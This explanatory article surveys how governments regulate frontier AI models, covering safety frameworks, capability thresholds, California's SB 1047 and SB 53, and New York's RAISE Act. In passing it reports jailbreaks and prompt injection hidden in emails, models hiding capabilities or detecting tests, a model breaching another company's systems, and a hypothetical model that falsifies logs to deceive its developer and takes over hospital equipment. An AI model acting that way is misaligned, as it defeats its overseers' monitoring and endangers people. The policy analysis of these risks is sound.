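# Government regulation of frontier AI models and developers' claims about dangerous capabilities

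## Frontier models, claims of danger and the ways to regulate them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, code and often images, so that one system can draft a contract, repair a program or answer questions about virology. Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same general ability might also help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, and the models increasingly carry out long tasks without a person watching each step. Since about 2023, governments have been asking whether these companies need specific rules. The question is hard to answer partly because most of the evidence about what a model can do comes from the company that made it.

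*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and some of the AI companies, defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The researchers chose "could" because many of the rules they had in mind would apply before anyone knew what the model was able to do. The debate about dangerous capabilities now centers on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act outside human control.

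Potential danger is hard to measure, so many laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### From a test to a claim

Developers usually begin by publishing a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do about them. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds and all twelve described safeguards for released models, but only eight gave conditions for halting development.

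OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then also be in place during development. In biology, High means that the model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Anderljung and colleagues reason the same way. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Fixing the baseline at 2021 also prevents a company from arguing that its new model adds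 nothing because last year's model was already helpful.

Evaluators may test a model by asking it exam questions, having it try to break into a simulated network, or giving it to novices and measuring how much further they get. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, so a low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort by the testers. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that merely asking a language model to reason step by step, or giving it a search engine or a calculator, can raise its performance considerably.

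The developer then compares the results with its threshold, but the comparison is often inconclusive. In the February 2026 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly come near some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had passed, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about an unreleased model called Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary finding that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for cyberattack. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has that capability, and it may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. Newspaper headlines tend to omit this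 distinction.

Before releasing a model, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that block harmful requests and answers), monitors use and may restrict access. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past these safeguards. The developer then publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results.

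### "Dangerous" and "safe enough"

This process can produce a danger claim, meaning a claim that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability. It can also produce a safety claim, meaning a claim that the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or use inside the company. Developers often make both claims about the same model on the same day.

Claims that a model is dangerous and claims that it is safe need different evidence. One successful break-in to a well-defended test network is strong evidence of danger, and anyone with access to the model can try to repeat it. A safety claim concerns what will *not* happen over millions of uses, so it needs a longer argument, part of it about training and monitoring that outsiders can see only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example. Its chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model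 pursues aims its developer never intended, bases its argument on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic then lists how it might be wrong, including that the models might hide more than the company believes or recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. The great merit of such an argument is that readers can challenge each claim separately, but most of the facts behind it are available only to the company.

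In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. Instead, it released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions while selected partners studied the full model.

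The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing up its claims. Jeremy Howard said he had no settled answer, but set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) because he thought that side of the debate had received little thoughtful input.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it. When its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that the model could be adapted to write extremist propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. One can read this as a false alarm or as a precaution that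 worked. A false alarm seems somewhat likelier, since according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, five other groups had already replicated the full model by the time of OpenAI's six-month review, and the review found no malicious use of the versions then available. But some of those groups also held their copies back, so the episode was not a clean test of either reading.

A company's claim that its model is dangerous is partly an advertisement, because it implies that the model is powerful. It can also help bring about rules that favor the company, a worry known as regulatory capture. But acting on such a claim can hold up the company's own work. After the Astra finding, OpenAI paused all work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026), it also stopped two weeks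 of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold, in part because another of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements were slowing its releases. A danger claim is more credible when the company holds up its own work in this way than when the claim accompanies a product launch.

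Commercial pressure mostly favours declaring a model safe, since the company can then sell it instead of leaving the market to competitors. A company that is wrong risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but these come later, if at all. The pressure shows in Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the company's reason: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI had much the same worry but drew a different conclusion. In December, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called for shared thresholds at which every leading developer would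 have to prove its safeguards, so that developers would not lose business by being careful.

### The tools, from mildest to strongest

Governments can do this job for the companies with a range of instruments. The table lists them roughly in order of force, except for liability, which comes last because it works on a different principle.

| Tool | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety framework and test results | Before or at release |
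| Incident reporting | The developer tells an agency about serious failures by a deadline | After a failure |
| Audit | An outside body checks the developer against a standard or its own framework | At intervals |
| Pre-release review | Government testers get the model before customers do | Before release |
| Licensing | The developer needs permission to release a model, or even to train it | Before release or training |
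| Emergency stop order | The government orders a developer to halt or withdraw a model | At any time |
| Liability | A court makes the developer pay for damage | After harm |

Under audits and less restrictive forms of regulation, the company decides whether to release a model. It can also keep that decision under pre-release review, if the testers only advise. Under licensing, the government decides.

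Stricter requirements have less political support. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including state bills, a European code and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. Many also require incident reports. Legislators disagree about audits. Several US states considered requiring outside evaluation but then dropped the idea, while Illinois kept the requirement in the bill it approved in 2026. One early California bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer state bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included this requirement. Even without such a law, the US government used export controls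 to cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Anderljung and colleagues have given the most detailed defence of licensing. One of their precedents is drug regulation, under which a company may sell only drugs that have passed the required tests. Their other two apply at an earlier stage. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it flies, and an American programme registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Early regulation matters because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally long before customers see them. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. They reserved it for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder tools looked inadequate.

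Liability law can regulate developers without permits or inspections. A person harmed by a model, or in some schemes a state's attorney general, sues the developer. The developer must pay damages if the court finds that it owed a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and caused the harm by doing so. The prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that American common law already contains such a duty, though Ball and Ramakrishnan have published differing views on whether new AI rules should displace it or build on it. The threat of damages deters least where the potential harm is greatest, because a victim may be unable to prove which of an attacker's many tools made the difference, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

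### The general case for rules, and the case against

Anderljung and colleagues base their argument on three problems. The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have sometimes appeared to improve suddenly (researchers dispute how real these jumps are). Nobody can test for every skill before release, and users keep finding new ones afterward by adding tools or training the model further.

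Deployed models are also hard to control. Users find jailbreaks, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones, because a propagandist and a marketing department both want persuasive copy.

Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights (the files that make up the model) on public websites. After such a leak, a regulator who waits for misuse in a hospital or bank will be regulating copies that nobody controls. The group therefore wanted rules for development as well as use.

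All three problems look at least as serious today as in 2023, when the group could still write that no deployed model appeared to have severely dangerous capabilities. But the argument establishes only that some public oversight is needed, and the objections bear on how much.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that premature rules might become hard to change, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that three years of work did not solve the problem. A law that forbids the release of models above a certain danger level would require an agency to make a measurement that the developer itself cannot make with confidence. This is a strong objection to hard limits but a much weaker one to disclosure and incident reporting, which are ways of getting better evidence. The immaturity of the tests also weakens the companies'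 safety claims, which depend on them.

Another objection is that regulation can protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. A compliance team or an outside audit costs a company of fifty people nearly as much as a company of five thousand, which has far more revenue to cover it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Legislators have mostly chosen instead to exempt small companies by setting high thresholds. These exemptions answer the objection as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models.

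Another argument against regulation is that it could help foreign rivals by slowing domestic developers. Under President Trump, the US government has made winning the AI race against China the centre of its policy and treated regulation largely as an obstacle, though CSIS notes that the government's concern about safety rose in 2026. A country can impose its rules on any foreign company that sells there, but it has little control over an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, if a developer elsewhere has put it online. The strength of the argument depends on how long a rule delays developers. Publishing a safety framework barely slows a developer down, whereas waiting six months for a licence might let a foreign competitor take the lead.

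### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House's science office, think that much of the trouble comes from regulating the wrong thing. A law that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations assumes that training compute roughly indicates how capable a model is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear whether a company should count the compute used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. A company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the count that keeps its model under it.

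Instead of relying on a proxy, the law could apply to any model with a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then escape regulation by not looking for such capabilities, when the public depends on them to look. There may be good replies to this objection, but it is serious for any rule whose burdens begin when a company finds a danger in its own model.

Their alternative is to regulate the developer as an organisation. Their illustrative wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. Financial regulation also focuses on companies, because a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill changes little after it leaves the factory. A company-based law can also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a stolen training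 method. It avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company reports at regular intervals on whatever capabilities it has discovered, and in between if it makes a major risky decision. Such a law could require only transparency or go as far as the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

Companies might split themselves up to stay below the spending line, but courts and regulators have long experience with that tactic, and there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to miss. Cheap models are a harder problem, because the law will not cover developers who spend far less than a billion dollars, even if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they say such a world would amply justify heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

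### Resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They see alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend, as only one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and they think keeping models out of the wrong hands will not be enough either. They call resilience, or society's ability to withstand misuse, the most neglected part of the portfolio and want it at the centre. In a resilient society, operators patch their software quickly, companies that make DNA to order check what customers order, and hospitals can keep working through an attack.

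Narayanan and Kapoor had made the case at greater length the year before in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a technology like electricity or the internet. Their 2026 essay, written with Bommasani, more or less assumes fast progress in capabilities and identifies human institutions as the bottleneck.

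The position is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's claim about a particular model. A patched server is safer against every attacker, whether or not OpenAI was right about Astra, and the protection holds against foreign and open-weight models too. Anderljung and colleagues also welcomed such measures, including DNA screening, as a complement to regulation. The camps disagree about whether resilience can provide most of the protection. It works better against cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find the flaw first, than against a new pathogen, where vaccines and protective equipment take months to reach people. Resilience also takes time to build, and defenders need to know what to prepare for. The developer will usually know that before anyone else, so even those who put resilience first have a reason to want disclosure.

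## California's SB 1047: a duty to prevent catastrophic harm, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have been the first law of its kind in the United States, and the fight over it shaped most of the state bills that followed.

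### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's existing Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

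The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other harms of similar severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

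The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, ensure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a safety framework with legal force. The protocol had to describe the company's tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and how the tests allowed for later changes to the model. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could have demanded the full one.

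The bill required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. This went well beyond disclosure but was not licensing, because the developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's approval.

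From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

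The bill also protected employees and contractors who told the state that a developer was breaking these rules, or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted this protection because of an incident he said he witnessed in 2022. According to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Kokotajlo believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

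The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the rules, but the main fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so if the compute cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and then $30 million. The state could also seek damages and ask a court for an order against a violation before any harm had occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

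### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Much of this was a compromise. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but it did not want the state to judge the plan in advance. Anthropic's own plan was less than a year old, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities, so a state agency might make the wrong practices compulsory. Anthropic proposed that the state act mainly after a catastrophe, when a company would share the liability if its poor plan had contributed to the harm.

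Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the outcome.

| Issue | Before the amendments | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new agency | A nine-member board within an existing agency |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Company decides the content; quality matters in court after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care"; quality matters in court |
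| Criminal penalties | Perjury for false certification | None | None |
| State action before harm | Large penalties possible | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Main fines need harm or an imminent threat; court orders do not |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | Yes |
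| Protection for contractors who report problems | Yes | No | Yes |

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. Wiener's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It especially valued the honesty requirement, since nothing then prevented a company from misdescribing its safety plan or test results. It still worried about the audits and about court orders issued before any harm occurred. The legislature was probably right to hold firm on court orders, since the threat of damages deters least in the catastrophic cases the bill was written for.

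### Opponents and supporters

OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to a state doing the regulating. It argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is close to fair, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them but did not explain what was wrong with the duties themselves. Its point about expertise was reasonable, but it depended on Congress passing a law, and Anthropic, which also saw a case for federal rules, doubted that Congress would act in time.

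Meta's objection was more practical. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its June letter, which said that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required. CalMatters reported Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, though ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto in September, saying that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". This was a poor description of the bill by then, because it required only reasonable care, which is not a guarantee, and a company that has taken such care is not culpable.

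Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued on 2 August that the bill's thresholds would soon cover startups. It counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and expected that number to at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained all three from scratch. The firm also noted that several startups had raised well over $100 million, but that does not mean any of them would spend that much on one model.

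The firm was more persuasive about perjury. The bill's earlier text required officers to certify their estimates of risk under penalty of perjury, and the firm predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. A letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. This was wrong, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the August amendments removed the criminal penalty.

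Other opponents thought existing law was enough. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted laws that hold bad actors responsible instead. Anthropic had already answered this well in July by distinguishing AI developers from laptop makers. Courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's attack, because the company has no realistic way to prevent one, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. A further criminal penalty is also unlikely to deter someone already planning mass murder.

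The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the youth group Encode Justice, one of its sponsors. They pointed out that the leading companies had already promised this kind of testing to the White House and at international summits. Wiener wanted to make the promises binding because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would be under. That concern looks well founded now that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause training. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed the bill, however, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California.

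### Who answers for a modified open-weight model?

The hardest dispute concerned open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers cannot shut down a model once other people have downloaded it, and that the bill did not explain how they were supposed to comply. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but feared that the bill would harm the open-source community. Meta added that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models.

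Wiener replied that the shutdown duty had never been meant for copies outside the developer's control. He amended the bill in June to make this explicit, but Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in August that the wording still limited the duty only for modified versions. The final text limited it for original models too. Wiener also answered the complaint about modifications by making anyone who fine-tuned a covered model beyond the thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million the developer of a new model, with the duties that came with it.

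The remaining, cheaper changes matter more, because removing a model's trained refusals costs far less than $10 million. The final text's list of modified copies for which the original developer remained responsible included those fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy that someone altered for a few thousand dollars. It was probably a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere required developers to assess, before release, what would happen if others removed the safeguards.

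The objection that a developer cannot control later modifications is true, but the developer does control whether to release the weights. Before deciding, it can try to remove the safeguards itself and test what the model will then do. The bill would not have blocked the release of a model that was harmless without safeguards, but there may be no reasonable way to publish the weights of one that was dangerous without them. Wiener was right that the bill did not ban open-weight models in general, but it could have banned the release of the most dangerous ones, and opponents had good reason to discuss it as a ban.

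Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open-weight models even though the bill was vetoed. This suggests that regulation was not the main obstacle for American developers, though it does not show that the bill would have been harmless.

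### The veto and the problem of size

Newsom (2024) accepted more of Wiener's case than most opponents did. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

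The premise is sound, since OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month as the veto, was small but capable. The power to update the bill's thresholds would not have solved this problem. The agency could have lowered the operation count, but the dollar amount was fixed, so a model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law.

If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to extend the law to them, so a veto that left large models uncovered as well was an odd response. Newsom also wanted rules based on a system's actual risks, and the bill already worked partly in this way. Compute and cost decided only which companies had to test their models, and whether a company could then release a model depended on the risk it found. A threshold like this is hard to avoid, because nobody knows a model's risks before testing it and a law cannot sensibly make every programmer test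 for bioweapons risks. An earlier draft also covered smaller models that performed similarly to a model trained with 10^26 operations, but the AI Alliance criticised it for relying on undefined benchmarks.

Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where people used it. Rules based on use make sense for a program that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment. They fit the harms covered by this bill much less well, because someone seeking help with a pathogen could ask the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes.

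Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for rules based on evidence. Anthropic itself had written in July that most current systems could not yet cause catastrophic harm, and the bill's ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" risk relied on still-immature tests. But the bill's records, audits and incident reports would have produced some of the missing evidence. In August, Anthropic forecast serious potential for misuse in perhaps one to three years. Two years later, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. At least for cyberattacks, Anthropic's forecast has held up better than NetChoice's word "theoretical".

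The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted experts, including Li, to help California write better rules.

### What came back

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, which again used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It brought back the earlier bill's provisions for published safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

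SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, its annual audits, its identity checks on cloud customers and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The 2026 Illinois bill brought back the audits, but none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared brought back the shutdown requirement.

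## Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the first American state laws written for developers of frontier models. Both require large developers to write and publish their own safety rules, and developers that break those rules can be fined. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released or sets a limit on acceptable risk. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

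The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, traces the idea of requiring disclosure to the experts whom Governor Newsom enlisted after vetoing SB 1047. In their June 2025 report, the experts noted that tobacco companies had concealed their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. They wanted policymakers and outside specialists to see what AI developers know about the risks of their products.

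### What SB 53 requires

A company's duties under California's SB 53 depend on two thresholds, according to the text in the legislative archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

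A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law lists these topics but lets the company decide what to do about each, so a developer that uses no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

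These requirements all concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

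Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role third parties played. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

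SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may report conduct that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if it breaks no law. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers illegal conduct.

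Only large developers can be fined under the Act. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

### New York's version

The text of the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate copies most of this word for word. The table shows the main provisions of both laws.

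| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
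| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle serious risks | None in the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
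| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file |

New York's office may matter more than the state's higher fines. Developers will fund the office, which can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators.

### Reporting a serious incident

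Both laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if no one is harmed, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

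Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that a model it uses internally has falsified the logs its engineers rely on and taken control of equipment in a large hospital's intensive care wards. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the deception did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Because patients could die, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must also report to New York's new office within 72 hours and to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

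Neither Act requires the company to tell the hospital or the public, though other laws might. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public will see anonymised totals in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither Act would have required a report if the model had instead broken into a software company without deceiving its developer, injuring anyone or causing $1 billion of damage.

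### What lobbying changed

Several of these limits were late concessions. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that date gave the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits in response to the bill's opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. They narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

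The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Their best argument, which resembled Newsom's objection to SB 1047, was that a revenue threshold misses small companies with risky models. Newsom's own experts had since given the same warning, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI, which also lobbied against SB 53, told Newsom almost the opposite, that smaller companies should not carry burdens meant for large ones. Legislators could not satisfy both complaints, and the higher revenue threshold did not address the trade groups' objection.

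Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, also argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The changes went further in New York. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It barred them from releasing a model they judged would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

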